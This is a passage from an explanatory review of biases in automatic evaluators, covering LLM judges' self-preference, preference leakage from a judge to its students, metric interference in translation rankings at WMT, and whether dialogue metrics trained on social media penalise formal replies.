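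Chae and colleagues removed differences in wording by having every model choose from the same sentences. Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points higher than other models', but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections among the best. Controlling for this brought the judges' average self-preference close to zero. When they let the effect differ between judges, its standard deviation was around half a point, which is large on a seven-point scale. Some judges may therefore favour their own selections while others mark theirs down, much as Yang and colleagues found with ordinary text.

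### Do judges recognise their own writing?

Panickssery and colleagues proposed in 2024 that judges favour their own text because they recognise it. On two sets of news summaries, models that were better at identifying their own summaries also favoured them more strongly. The correlation fits this explanation, but it would also appear if a distinctive style both made a model's text easier to recognise and led the model to rate it higher.

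Roytburg and colleagues repeated the summary experiment with their control, using GPT-5 to decide which summaries were worse. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 voted for their own worse summaries 47% to 50% of the time, and for other models' worse summaries 67% to 70% of the time. The measured self-preference was therefore negative, between −18 and −23 percentage points. These two older models may have written poorer summaries than the comparison models, in which case a fair judge would vote for their summaries less often. The result therefore doesn't prove a bias against their own text, but it leaves little support for the original finding of self-preference on this task. Roytburg and colleagues did not measure recognition, so the result is not direct evidence about it.

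Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference correlates with a judge's ability to recognise its own outputs. But the preference could be influencing the recognition, since a judge may be more likely to identify an output as its own when it rates that output as correct.

### What happens when judges know who wrote the text?

Experiments with labels test more directly whether authorship matters, because the same text can carry different names. Chae and colleagues used pairs of selections, one by the judge and one by another model, that the judge had scored almost equally without labels. They found a gap of about 0.4 points between the labels "your own selection" and "another language model", in the same direction for all ten judges.

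Compared with their earlier scores for the unlabelled text, six judges widened the gap in both directions, scoring text higher when it was labelled as their own and lower when it was labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for text labelled as their own, and GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for text labelled as another model's. The true author made no difference, but this follows from the experiment's design, which paired selections that the same judge had already scored similarly.

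The effect was weaker on more realistic material. Chae and colleagues had the ten models write 90 research proposals, which another model rewrote in a uniform style. Telling a judge that a proposal was its own raised the overall score by 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. It raised the novelty score by a similar amount but lowered the feasibility score by 0.1, so the label doesn't make a judge more generous on every criterion.

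Ansari and colleagues found a small change in the opposite direction. When they showed judges the name of the model that had written each answer, on 200 of the medical questions, the average self-preference fell from 1.24 to 1.15 places. Hiding names therefore does little to prevent self-preference, because judges favoured their own answers even without seeing them.

The two results are compatible because "your own selection" directly identifies the text as the judge's own, while a name such as GPT-5.6 Sol does so only if the judge knows that the name is its own. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), a study of word associations, found that models tended to prefer the name of whichever model they thought they were at the time.

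The name attached to a text can also affect its score. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judged their own and one another's texts under true and false names. One preference score for Claude's writing fell from 60% under its true name to about 18% under Gemini's. With the true names visible, Gemini gave its own texts only 11%. The names seem to have influenced Gemini more than any preference for its own work did.

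Reputation can change D even if a judge ranks its own answer as before, because the other seven judges see the names too. If a respected name leads them to rank an answer higher, the gap between their ranking and the author's narrows. This could explain why Claude Opus 5 was the only model whose own D fell by a statistically clear amount. It already ranked its answers almost at the top, and the other judges may have ranked them higher once they saw its name.

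## What happens when an evaluator helped to build the system it grades?

Developers often use an evaluator while building a system, then use the same evaluator or a closely related one to measure the system's quality. In one common case, they train a new model on responses written by a language model, then use that language model to judge the new model's answers. In another, they use a metric to select which of a system's candidate outputs to keep, then score the selected outputs with the same metric. In both cases, the score can rise more than the quality does, even though the evaluator didn't write the text it grades.

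### Students of the judge

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies the first case, in which a generator writes the training responses, a student model learns from them, and a judge grades the student. Preference leakage is the extra score that a judge gives a student because the judge is related to the student's generator. The two may be the same model, one may descend from the other, or both may belong to the same developer's model family. The leakage probably occurs because the student imitates its generator's style, formatting and wording, and a judge that favours these features in the generator's text also favours them in the student's.

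Three generators, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, each answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of each student model on each set of answers. The students were versions of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B that had only been through pretraining, because later training stages might already have included other models' responses. All three generators then judged the students against each other in pairs on two benchmarks of open-ended requests, Arena-Hard (500 requests) and AlpacaEval 2.0 (805).

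To measure leakage, let W(i, j) be the win rate that judge j gives to the student of model i. For a contest between the students of models i and j, the preference leakage score is

PLS(i, j) = ½ × [(W(i, i) − A_i) / A_i + (W(j, j) − A_j) / A_j],

where A_i is the average win rate of i's student over the two judges, and A_j is the same for j's student. Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student 60% of the wins against Gemini's student, while Gemini gives its own student 60%. Each student then has 60% from its own judge, 40% from the other and an average of 50%. Both terms are (60 − 50)/50, so the score is 20%.

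When the students are evenly matched and there are no ties, the score equals the gap between the judges in percentage points. For the same gap, the score is higher when the students are unevenly matched. If one student wins 30% according to its own judge and 10% according to the other, the gap is 20 points, but the score's two terms are 50% and 12.5%, which average to about 31%.

| Student model | Generators and judges | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
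|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | GPT-4o and Gemini | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Mistral 7B | GPT-4o and Llama | −1.5% | 1.4% | −0.1% |
| Mistral 7B | Llama and Gemini | 13.1% | 19.8% | 16.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | GPT-4o and Gemini | 37.1% | 18.6% | 27.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | GPT-4o and Llama | 1.0% | 2.3% | 1.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama and Gemini | 25.4% | 18.4% | 21.9% |

Li and colleagues conclude that leakage is widespread, but all the high scores involve Gemini. There is practically no leakage between GPT-4o and Llama. These two may favour much the same style, so that each rates the other's student as highly as its own, or it may be that only Gemini favours its student. The score can't distinguish these possibilities, because it measures how much two judges disagree, not which of them is wrong. If two students are equally good, and GPT-4o splits the wins 50–50 while Gemini gives its own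 student 70%, the score is about 21% even though only Gemini is biased. Llama's judgments of the GPT-4o and Gemini students could help to settle the question, but the formula leaves them out.

The method's strength is that both judges compare the same responses. If one student simply writes better, both judges should rate its responses higher, and the score should stay near zero.

### Distance from the generator

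Most of the follow-up experiments used the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, whose score was 23.6% when the generators themselves were the judges. The score was 8.9% with GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which come from the same series as the generators, and 2.8% with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Li and colleagues attribute the decline to weaker relatedness, but some of it could come from weaker judges. GPT-3.5 probably makes more random errors than GPT-4o, and random errors push every win rate toward 50%, which shrinks the gap between the judges.

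Leakage also persisted when the researchers had the fine-tuned Mistral students write new training data and trained fresh Mistral models on it. These second-generation students were never trained on responses from GPT-4o or Gemini, but the score was still 19.3% when the new data answered the original prompts and 22.3% when it answered different ones. A model that was never trained on a judge's own text may therefore still inherit the judge's style from an open dataset that another model wrote.

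The training method made a large difference to the score. The 23.6% comes from ordinary fine-tuning, where the student learns to reproduce the generator's responses word by word. In a second version, the student first trained on human-written responses. The generator then only chose between two responses to each prompt, and the student learned from these choices through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The score was 5.2%. In a third version, the student had no further training, but its prompt contained four of the generator's responses as examples. The score was −2.7%.

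DPO's low score suggests that copying the generator's text contributes more to leakage than learning the judge's preferences does, at least with this amount of training. This is somewhat surprising, since DPO trains the student directly on those preferences.

Mixing the generator's responses with human-written ones, or with responses from many models, lowered the score roughly in proportion to the generator's share, but no share was small enough to eliminate leakage. The smallest students had the highest scores, possibly because a small model learns the form of the responses more easily than their substance.

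### What the judge responds to

Judges can't reliably identify their students' text. When Li and colleagues tested this, the judges' accuracy ranged from 30% to 53%, about what guessing would achieve. A small BERT classifier, trained to identify which of the three generators a student had learned from, was right 82.4% of the time, against 33% for guessing. The tasks differ, but the classifier's success shows that the students' text carries clear traces of its origin. The judges probably respond to these traces without recognising whose text it is.

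To find out which traces matter, the researchers had another model, Qwen3 8B, rewrite the students' responses to neutralise one kind of feature at a time. Gemini 2.0 replaced Gemini 1.5 as a judge because the older model was no longer available. For the students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% without the original style, to 9.8% without the original formatting and to 11.2% without the original wording. For the students of Llama and Gemini, removing style or formatting cut the score only from 18.8% to about 14.5%, and changing the wording hardly affected it.

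Style and formatting explain roughly half of the leakage in one pair and less than a quarter in the other. These shares may be too high, because the same Qwen model produced all the rewritten responses, which would make them more alike whatever feature it was supposed to change.

Leakage also depended on the type of question. It was lowest for mathematics, where a judge can check the answer, and higher for writing and programming.

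### Does leakage change leaderboards?

AlpacaEval 2.0 uses a version of GPT-4 as its judge, so Li and colleagues looked for models trained on GPT-4's output that ranked higher there than on Arena, which uses human votes. They found three, the 7B, 13B and 33B versions of the chatbot Vicuna, which ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval. GPT-4 itself ranked one place higher.

This evidence is very weak. An average of 1.33 places across three models is only four places in total, and all three models belong to one line. Two leaderboards with different questions will rank some systems differently, and there is no comparison with similar chatbots that hadn't learned from GPT-4. The researchers say that few developers disclose which models wrote their training data, which limits how many cases anyone can check.

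Li and colleagues ran a more informative test using human labels. They had GPT-4 judge pairs of responses that people had already compared, where one response in each pair came from a student of GPT-4 such as Vicuna or Alpaca. GPT-4's rate of choosing the response people had rejected was 17.8 percentage points higher when that response was the student's. This fits preference leakage, but if the students usually wrote the better response, noisy human votes could produce some of the gap even with a fair judge.

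### Choosing outputs with a metric

The second route doesn't need any training. A translation system normally uses greedy decoding, which takes the most probable next token at each step and produces a single translation. It can instead sample many translations and use an evaluator to choose one. With a reference-free metric, the system can simply score every candidate and keep the highest-scoring one. QUARTZ, which COMET-22 ranked well above its place in the experts' ranking, worked this way.

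Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding makes the same kind of selection possible with a reference-based metric, by treating the candidates as references for one another. From a set C of candidates, it picks

the y in C that maximises (1/|C|) × Σ M(y, y′),

where M is the metric and the sum runs over all candidates y′ in C. Suppose there are three candidates, and the metric gives a similarity of 0.8 to the first and second, 0.6 to the first and third, and 0.7 to the second and third. Leaving out each candidate's comparison with itself, the averages are 0.70, 0.75 and 0.65, so the method chooses the second. The idea is that a translation close to most of the others is unlikely to contain an unusual mistake.

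Any such selection inflates the chosen candidate's score on the metric used to select it. Suppose a metric's score is the sum of a candidate's true quality and an unrelated error, each with a standard deviation of 1 across candidates. The best-scoring of 20 candidates will, on average, score about 2.6 points above the typical candidate. Only half of that, 1.3 points, is better quality, and the rest is error in its favour.

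Switching to a second metric helps only if its errors differ from those of the first. If the two metrics' errors have a correlation of 0.7, the second metric will show a gain of about 2.2 points, still far above the real gain of 1.3. If the candidates hardly differ in quality, nearly all of the gain on the first metric will be error.

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call this problem metric interference, which they define as using the same or related metrics to build a system and to evaluate it. They expect it to be worse when developers use the metric to choose the final outputs than when they use it in training.

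Their experiments support this. To test the training route, they fine-tuned Gemma 2B, a small language model, on 80,000 translations from a pool of 10 million. They trained one version on a random sample and the others on the translations that CometKiwi, MetricX or XCOMET scored highest. For English to Chinese, each of these metrics gave its highest score to the model trained on its own selection. CometKiwi, for example, gave its own model 73.0, MetricX's 72.1, XCOMET's 68.5 and the random one 67.8. But most metrics, including BLEU, scored models trained on filtered data above the one trained on random data. So filtering probably improved the translations, and interference mainly makes it hard to tell which filter worked best.

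With MBR decoding, some metrics showed an improvement and others did not. Pombal and colleagues sampled 20 candidates per passage from Tower-v2 7B, a language model specialised in translation. The table shows some of the English-to-Chinese results. For MetricX, lower scores are better.

| How the translation was chosen | BLEU | chrF | COMET-22 | BLEURT | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 44.46 | 43.23 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 1.40 |
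| MBR with COMET-22 | 40.21 | 39.75 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 1.30 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 39.14 | 38.91 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 1.29 |
| MBR with chrF | 43.97 | 43.45 | 87.15 | 72.78 | 1.42 |
| MBR with BLEU | 44.34 | 42.99 | 87.17 | 72.79 | 1.43 |

COMET-22 and BLEURT each gave its highest score to the translations it had selected. MetricX rated both sets above greedy decoding, but BLEU and chrF, which compare words and characters, rated both much lower than greedy decoding. COMET-22 and BLEURT also rated each other's selections slightly below greedy decoding. But in the other three translation directions, the scores from all the trained metrics rose or fell together.

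Language-model judges showed the same pattern on Chinese-to-English translations. Prometheus 2, an open model trained to grade text, scored the greedy translations 3.54 and the ones it had chosen 4.06, but COMET-22 scored the greedy ones 81.6 and the chosen ones 80.8. InstructScore, a model that lists a translation's errors, also scored the translations it had chosen higher than the greedy ones, while COMET-22 and chrF scored them lower.

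### What human raters thought

The drop in BLEU doesn't prove that the translations got worse. *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) therefore used human raters. The researchers sampled 128 candidates per passage from Gemini 1.0 Pro and used each of many metrics separately to choose among them.

On average across all languages, using MetricX to choose translations reduced MetricX's own error score from 1.58 to 0.66. It also raised the score on XCOMET-XXL, another developer's metric, from 82.3 to 85.5. Someone who followed the common advice to evaluate with a different metric would have reported a clear improvement.

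The raters marked errors in 400 passages for each of six language pairs, and translations chosen by a single metric were mostly no better than greedy ones. In a few cases they were significantly worse, such as MetricX's choices for Chinese to English.

In one Chinese text, for example, an online seller says that an order hasn't shipped yet and can go out in the afternoon. MBR decoding with MetricX or XCOMET-XXL chose a translation in which the sellers "don't have it in stock yet". The raters counted this as a serious error in meaning and gave the translation 11 penalty points, compared with 1 for the greedy version. MetricX and XCOMET-XXL scored it better than the greedy version, while CometKiwi scored it worse. If many of the sampled candidates contain the same plausible mistake, MBR decoding will favour that mistake, because the metric compares candidates only with one another and may not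 use the source at all.

Earlier studies had found that people did prefer translations chosen this way. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the underlying systems have changed. Selection with a single metric still tended to improve fluency in widely spoken languages, but it often made the meaning less accurate. When systems wrote clumsy sentences, the gain in fluency outweighed the loss of accuracy. Gemini's greedy translations were already fluent, and raters marked fewer errors in them than in the human references. The study is limited because only one rater judged each translation and all the candidates came from one language model.

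### One system at the top of the 2025 rankings

WMT's 2025 translation competition shows how interference can affect a real ranking. The organisers first ranked all systems with AutoRank, which combines five evaluators for most language pairs. Three are trained metrics (MetricX, XCOMET and CometKiwi), and two are language-model judges (GPT-4.1 and Cohere's Command A) that use a grading prompt called GEMBA-ESA. AutoRank puts the five scores on a common scale, averages them and converts the result so that the best system gets 1. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* warns that this ranking may favour systems that use a metric to choose among candidate translations, and notes that some entrants had used GEMBA-ESA as a reward in training.

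According to Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, 11 teams reported using MBR decoding. The most striking case was Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter system whose developers had used XCOMET-XXL and the GEMBA prompt (with DeepSeek V3 as the judge) as training signals. AutoRank put it first in 15 of the 16 language pairs that human raters also evaluated, but the raters ranked it clearly lower in most of them. The table compares it with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the raters ranked as the best or joint best machine system in 14 pairs. The ranks count a human translation as a competitor, and a range means that the difference between neighbouring systems could be due to chance.

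| Language pair | Shy: AutoRank | Shy: human score (rank) | Gemini: AutoRank | Gemini: human score (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Italian | 1.0 | 78.7 (1–4) | 4.4 | 79.4 (1–4) |
| English–Chinese | 1.0 | 88.2 (2–4) | 4.0 | 83.8 (6–11) |
| English–Czech | 1.0 | 87.1 (2) | 3.4 | 88.7 (1) |
| English–Icelandic | 1.0 | 63.2 (5) | 1.8 | 77.6 (2) |
| English–Japanese | 1.0 | 79.9 (8–12) | 2.5 | 85.8 (2–4) |
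| English–Egyptian Arabic | 1.0 | 3.2 (11–16) | 5.8 | 60.6 (4) |

The Arabic result makes the problem look worse than it is. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, and raters gave them almost no credit. A metric that doesn't check the variety would fail to penalize this, even if no system had been trained on that metric.

Shy was also a good system for its size. Among open-weight systems with at most 20 billion parameters, it ranked first in human ratings for 10 language pairs. Training on metrics probably improved its translations, but by less than the metrics suggested.

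The five separate scores behind AutoRank make it easier to see where the extra credit came from. These are the scores for four systems on English to Czech. For MetricX, closer to zero is better.

| System | Human score | AutoRank | XCOMET | MetricX | GPT-4.1 as judge | Command A as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.7 | 3.4 | 0.574 | −6.2 | 91.5 | 83.8 |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 87.1 | 1.0 | 0.639 | −5.5 | 89.4 | 83.7 |
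| Claude 4 | 79.6 | 9.0 | 0.522 | −7.9 | 83.0 | 78.6 |
| Laniqo | 66.1 | 8.8 | 0.608 | −6.5 | 69.9 | 67.3 |

Both language-model judges put these four systems in the same order as the human rater, but the trained metrics didn't. XCOMET gave its highest score to Shy, by a wide margin, and its second highest to Laniqo, a small system that chose its outputs with MBR decoding and reference-free metrics. The rater placed Laniqo between 17th and 19th. Laniqo still had a slightly better AutoRank than Claude 4, which the rater scored 13.5 points higher. One person rated all the Czech translations, so small differences mean little, but a 13.5-point gap is hard to dismiss.

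One team entered CommandA-WMT, a version of Command A tuned for the competition, and the organisers added the standard model. The tuned version used preference training and MBR decoding. In the eight language pairs where raters scored both versions, AutoRank ranked the tuned version higher in all eight and the raters scored it higher in six, so most of the improvement seems to have been real. On Czech to German, however, the tuned version had a better AutoRank than the standard model (2.1 against 4.8) but a lower human score (85.6 against 86.8). Both entries may also have benefited from having their own base model as one of AutoRank's five evaluators.

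Kocmi and colleagues say only that Shy's training signals may explain the discrepancy. Other systems dropped similarly from automatic to human rank, and at least some of them had used metrics in training or selection. The English to Maasai result doesn't fit this explanation, because Shy still came first when AutoRank used only chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts words, and not XCOMET or GEMBA. However, all the Maasai translations were very poor, with no human score above 10 out of 100, so this result may not apply to better translations.

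Interference could also help explain why YiSi-1, BERTScore and chrF beat the trained metrics on single passages in the 2025 metrics competition. Developers had tuned many of that year's systems on trained metrics, but presumably few on these three. New metrics would also have been affected if they shared the errors of the old ones. The organisers did not test this explanation, and the harder texts and new languages could also have contributed to the result.

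The organisers also used AutoRank to choose about 18 systems per language pair for the raters to evaluate, starting with the eight best open systems under the size limit. For the systems that were not chosen, including 23 on English to Czech, the automatic rank was the official result.

### New rules for 2026

The organisers changed this procedure for the next competition. WMT (2026) announced that it would publish no preliminary automatic ranking and that people would evaluate every main entry, apart from obviously broken ones. If there were too many entries, the organisers might leave out only the worst of the systems outside the size and licence limits. The evaluation would be contrastive, with raters comparing competing translations, and weaker systems would appear less and less often as the ratings came in. The organisers seem to have followed this plan, since their findings paper, cited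 in *North Small Translate* (2026), has the subtitle "Contrastive dynamic human evaluation at scale".

A system tuned on metrics should therefore no longer be able to push another out of the human evaluation. The new rules also make interference harder to notice, because there is no official automatic ranking to compare with the human one. Individual evaluators still produce their own automatic rankings. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), for example, ranks systems called Wayfinder and Lumen near the top, alongside GPT 5.5, and small open models near the bottom. That ranking uses no human ratings, so it can't show whether any of these systems has an inflated score.

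References can also be selected automatically. According to WMT (2026), any references in the 2026 metrics competition are machine translations that people have corrected, that software has selected and reviewed, or both. A reference-based metric would then reward similarity to a machine translation. If a trained metric selected that translation, systems that use the same metric to choose their outputs could gain an advantage even when scored with BLEU or chrF.

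Some entrants have moved from trained metrics to language-model judges. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry that sampled eight translations each from Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4. Gemini 3.5 Flash then compared the candidates in pairs, seeing each pair in both orders, and the candidate with the best win-loss record became the final output.

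Before choosing this method, they tested it on translations that people had rated in 2025. For Chinese, each test had eight translations of the same English passage. A large version of CometKiwi picked the best one 14.1% of the time, barely above the 12.5% expected from guessing, while Gemini picked it 20.2% of the time. For Russian, Gemini's success rate was 36%. Interference may partly explain CometKiwi's poor result, since many of the 2025 systems had already used such metrics to choose or improve their translations. The remaining differences between those translations would mostly be ones that the metrics can't detect.

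Gemini would be in a similar position if it evaluated the 2026 entry. It picked each of the entry's translations from 16 candidates, so its scores for them would be too high, and the scores of a related Gemini model might also be too high.

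## Do evaluators trained on social-media conversation penalise formal text?

Several chatbot evaluators were trained on conversations from Twitter or Reddit, where most messages are short and casual. Such an evaluator might give low scores to long, formal or carefully structured replies just because they were rare in its training data. Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues (2021) suggested something similar in *Investigating the Impact of Pre-trained Language Models on Dialog Evaluation*, after evaluators built on DialoGPT, a conversation model trained on Reddit, did surprisingly badly. They noted that Reddit text is "more casual and colloquial in style" than their test conversations, which people had written for specific purposes.

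It is plausible that evaluators trained on social-media conversation penalise formal text, but the direct evidence is very weak. No study seems to have compared such an evaluator's scores for formal and casual versions of the same replies when human raters found both versions equally good. Most of the available evidence is correlations with human ratings, which measure how well an evaluator ranks replies, not whether it scores formal ones too low.

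### Four ways of learning from social media

The best-known evaluators trained on social-media conversation use that text in different ways, so they wouldn't all penalise formality for the same reason. Lowe and colleagues used Twitter conversations both to train the encoder of their metric, ADEM, and to collect its human ratings, so a formal reply would be unfamiliar at both stages. A penalty for length is less likely, since they balanced the training data by length.

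*Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining* (Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues, 2020) introduces DEB, a BERT model trained further on 727 million pairs of a Reddit conversation and a reply. The model learned to fill in missing words and to distinguish the real reply from one taken at random from another conversation. The random replies were also from Reddit and presumably just as casual, so formality alone would not have helped the model spot them. A mismatch in formality might have helped, because a formal reply in a casual thread probably came from another conversation. DEB could therefore penalise formal replies in casual conversations but not in formal ones.

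FED uses DialoGPT without any training on ratings. It calculates how probable certain follow-up remarks, such as praise or a complaint, would be after the reply. The probability of the reply itself doesn't count, so a formal reply would score lower only if DialoGPT assigned a lower probability to positive remarks after it or a higher probability to negative ones.

DialogRPT consists of several models trained on feedback from Reddit users, including their votes. These models would learn to penalise formality if Reddit users tended to vote against formal text.

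### Twitter compared with chat written for research

*A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics* (Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri, 2021) provides the broadest comparison, testing 23 metrics on 10 datasets. The table shows the metrics' correlations with human ratings of single replies on six of those datasets. Paid crowd workers wrote most of the conversations outside the Twitter set. They discuss facts in TopicalChat and play assigned characters in PersonaChat and ConvAI2, while the last two sets cover everyday life and emotional situations.

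| Metric and its conversation data | Twitter | TopicalChat | PersonaChat | ConvAI2 | DailyDialog | EmpatheticDialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADEM (Twitter) | 0.151 | −0.060† | −0.141 | −0.060† | 0.064† | −0.036† |
| Deep AM-FM (Twitter) | 0.326 | 0.285 | 0.228 | 0.117 | 0.026† | 0.083† |
| DEB (Reddit, then DailyDialog++) | 0.211 | 0.180 | 0.291 | 0.426 | 0.337 | 0.356 |
| FED (Reddit) | −0.106 | −0.124 | −0.028† | −0.090 | 0.080† | −0.014† |
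| DialogRPT (Reddit feedback) | 0.170 | 0.120 | −0.064† | 0.137 | 0.000† | 0.211 |
| GRADE (DailyDialog) | 0.119 | 0.200 | 0.358 | 0.566 | 0.278 | 0.330 |
| BERTScore (none) | 0.369 | 0.298 | 0.152 | 0.225 | 0.129 | 0.046† |

† Not statistically different from zero.

ADEM's correlation fell from 0.151 on Twitter to −0.060 on TopicalChat, which seems to fit the hypothesis. The TopicalChat figure comes from only 300 replies and has a margin of error of about ±0.11, so the drop is real but the correlation could well be zero. However, the correlation fell more between two Twitter datasets. It was 0.436 on the test set of Lowe and colleagues, so it dropped by 0.285 on the second Twitter dataset, compared with a further 0.211 on TopicalChat.

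ADEM's failure on the last three datasets can also be explained without its Twitter training. RUBER, another older metric without large-scale pretraining, failed on all three too, with correlations between −0.03 and −0.08. Yeh and colleagues had trained it on DailyDialog, so these conversations should have resembled its training data. However, RUBER did much better than ADEM on TopicalChat, with a correlation of 0.247.

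FED failed on both Twitter and TopicalChat, which is little evidence about the effect of register (the level of formality and the conventions of a kind of writing). It failed partly because Yeh and colleagues averaged the separate scores it produces for different qualities. On another set of DailyDialog replies, which people had rated only for coherence, the researchers used FED's coherence score, and its correlation with the human ratings was 0.485.

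FED did better on Twitter in a later study. For *RADE*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2023) collected new replies and ratings for conversations from the same Twitter source. One version of FED had a correlation of 0.241 there, 0.202 on EmpatheticDialogues and 0.138 on PersonaChat. The hypothesis predicts this order, but METEOR, which matches words with a reference and is not trained on Reddit, showed a similar decline (0.202, 0.182 and 0.099), so PersonaChat may simply have been harder to evaluate.

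DEB scored twice as high on ConvAI2 (0.426) as on Twitter (0.211), the opposite of what one would expect if training on Reddit had made it unsuitable for other text. GRADE, which is also built on BERT but wasn't trained on Reddit, had an even larger gap, with 0.566 on ConvAI2 and 0.119 on Twitter. The Twitter set was apparently harder for both metrics, so DEB's higher score on ConvAI2 doesn't rule out some harm from Reddit training.

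Deep AM-FM, which compares a reply with a reference, did well on Twitter and poorly on the last three datasets. Yeh and colleagues suggest that its language model, trained on Twitter, couldn't deal with replies written by annotators. But BERTScore, which also uses a reference and wasn't trained on conversations, declined similarly, and Deep AM-FM did well on TopicalChat, whose conversations are about as unlike ordinary tweets as any in the table. A more likely cause is that the last three datasets contain replies from better chatbots, which a comparison with a single reference often can't tell apart.

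The results for DialogRPT are no clearer. Its correlations were higher on EmpatheticDialogues than on Twitter in both studies, at 0.211 against 0.170 in 2021 and 0.267 against −0.066 in 2023.

### What else differs between the datasets

Formality is only one of many differences between the Twitter set and TopicalChat. The conversation before each reply averages 31 words on Twitter and 236 on TopicalChat. ADEM has to compress this whole context into 50 numbers, and its Twitter training data included few long conversations. The topics also differ, and a metric may fail on a discussion of unfamiliar facts because it can't represent them, even if the style doesn't affect its scores.

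Reply length differs much less, averaging 20 words on Twitter and 22 on TopicalChat. Replies in PersonaChat and ConvAI2 average only 11 or 12 words, so a penalty for long replies would affect the Twitter set more than these two. ADEM nonetheless had its lowest correlation on PersonaChat. The comparison therefore does not really test how these metrics treat long replies.

The chatbots that wrote the replies also vary. Fairly simple neural networks produced the Twitter replies, while ConvAI2 includes stronger systems such as DialoGPT. FED is built on DialoGPT, so it might favour that system's replies, as any evaluator might when grading output from the model it is built on.

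It is also doubtful that the Twitter set is casual. Shi and colleagues describe its conversations as exchanges between a customer and an agent. Company agents usually write more politely than people chatting with friends, so the set may differ less in formality from TopicalChat than the name "Twitter" suggests.

In DEB's second stage of training, Sai and colleagues fine-tuned it on DailyDialog++, their extension of DailyDialog, which has five relevant replies for each of about 19,000 conversations. They had told the annotators who wrote the new replies to avoid short, generic answers and to use at least 8 to 10 words. If Reddit had taught the model to prefer very short replies, this fine-tuning could have removed that preference.

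Sai and colleagues also tested how accurately the model, before fine-tuning, could separate relevant replies in DailyDialog++ from random ones. The original BERT was right 72.7% of the time, BERT with the Reddit training 84.2%, and the fine-tuned version 88.3%. Training on Reddit conversations therefore made the model considerably better at judging replies written by annotators, even before it had trained on any of those replies. However, the replies were about everyday life and averaged ten words, so the result may not extend to long or very formal text.

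### DialoGPT and a missing control

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the hypothesis, avoided the problem of later fine-tuning by building three simple metrics on eight pretrained language models without training them further. The first metric measures how similar a reply is to a reference, the second measures how similar it is to the conversation so far, and the third measures the probability the language model assigns to the conversation with the reply added.

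On the two similarity metrics, seven of the eight models did best on TopicalChat, with average correlations between 0.18 and 0.38. The eighth, DialoGPT, averaged 0.11 on TopicalChat and about the same on PersonaChat and a set of DailyDialog conversations. This is the most suggestive evidence for the hypothesis, since DialoGPT was the only model trained on Reddit conversations and the only one that did no better on the more formal TopicalChat.

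Zhang and colleagues attribute the other models' success to their training on Wikipedia, because people in TopicalChat discuss facts from Wikipedia. That training could give the models an advantage in knowledge as much as in style. XLNet's average correlation over all three metrics was 0.10, about as low as DialoGPT's 0.11, although XLNet wasn't trained on Reddit conversations.

If DialoGPT penalised formal text because it assigned that text low probability, the effect should be clearest on the probability metric. But its correlation on that metric was 0.11, slightly higher than those of DeBERTa (0.08) and ELECTRA (0.07), which lack its Reddit training. GPT-2 would have been a better control because it has the same architecture as DialoGPT but was trained on general web text. It was not among the eight models.

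### Why these correlations can't reveal a constant penalty

Subtracting the same number of points from every reply's score in TopicalChat would not change a metric's correlation there. Similarly, ADEM's leave-one-system-out test would not have revealed a constant penalty on HRED's replies. DEB's correlation of 0.180 is therefore compatible with a large penalty for formality, and ADEM's correlation of −0.060 could arise without any penalty if its scores were mostly noise.

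The correlation with human ratings would change if the evaluator took more points off the more formal replies within a dataset. It would usually fall if raters preferred the formal replies. If raters disliked them, the penalty could raise the correlation and make the evaluator look better. Combining the Twitter and TopicalChat ratings wouldn't solve the problem, because one group of replies may really be better than the other.

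Accuracy with a fixed cut-off is more informative, because a constant penalty can push good replies below the cut-off. Sai and colleagues counted a reply as relevant if a trained metric scored it above 0.5. Half of the replies in their test were relevant. The version of DEB trained only on Reddit was 84.2% accurate overall, so it can have rejected at most about 32% of the relevant replies. After fine-tuning, DEB accepted 87.9% of them. Any general penalty on these replies must therefore have been too small to push most of the relevant ones below the cut-off.

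In the same study, ADEM's scores were nearly all close to the middle of the scale, even after the researchers fine-tuned it on their data. So a penalty that looks tiny in points could drop a reply below many others.

### The same reply in two registers

A direct test would keep the content of each reply the same and change only the register. For example, a person asks when a museum is open. The casual reply is "shut mondays, try tues", and the formal one is "The museum is closed on Mondays. I would suggest visiting on Tuesday." Human raters see each version in the conversation and rate it, and the evaluator scores both. For pair i, the gap is

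dᵢ = score(casual version) − score(formal version).

The estimate is the mean gap across n pairs, and its 95% interval is roughly the mean ± 1.96 × SD/√n, where SD is the standard deviation of the gaps. The following numbers are invented and assume 200 pairs, with evaluators and raters both scoring from 1 to 5.

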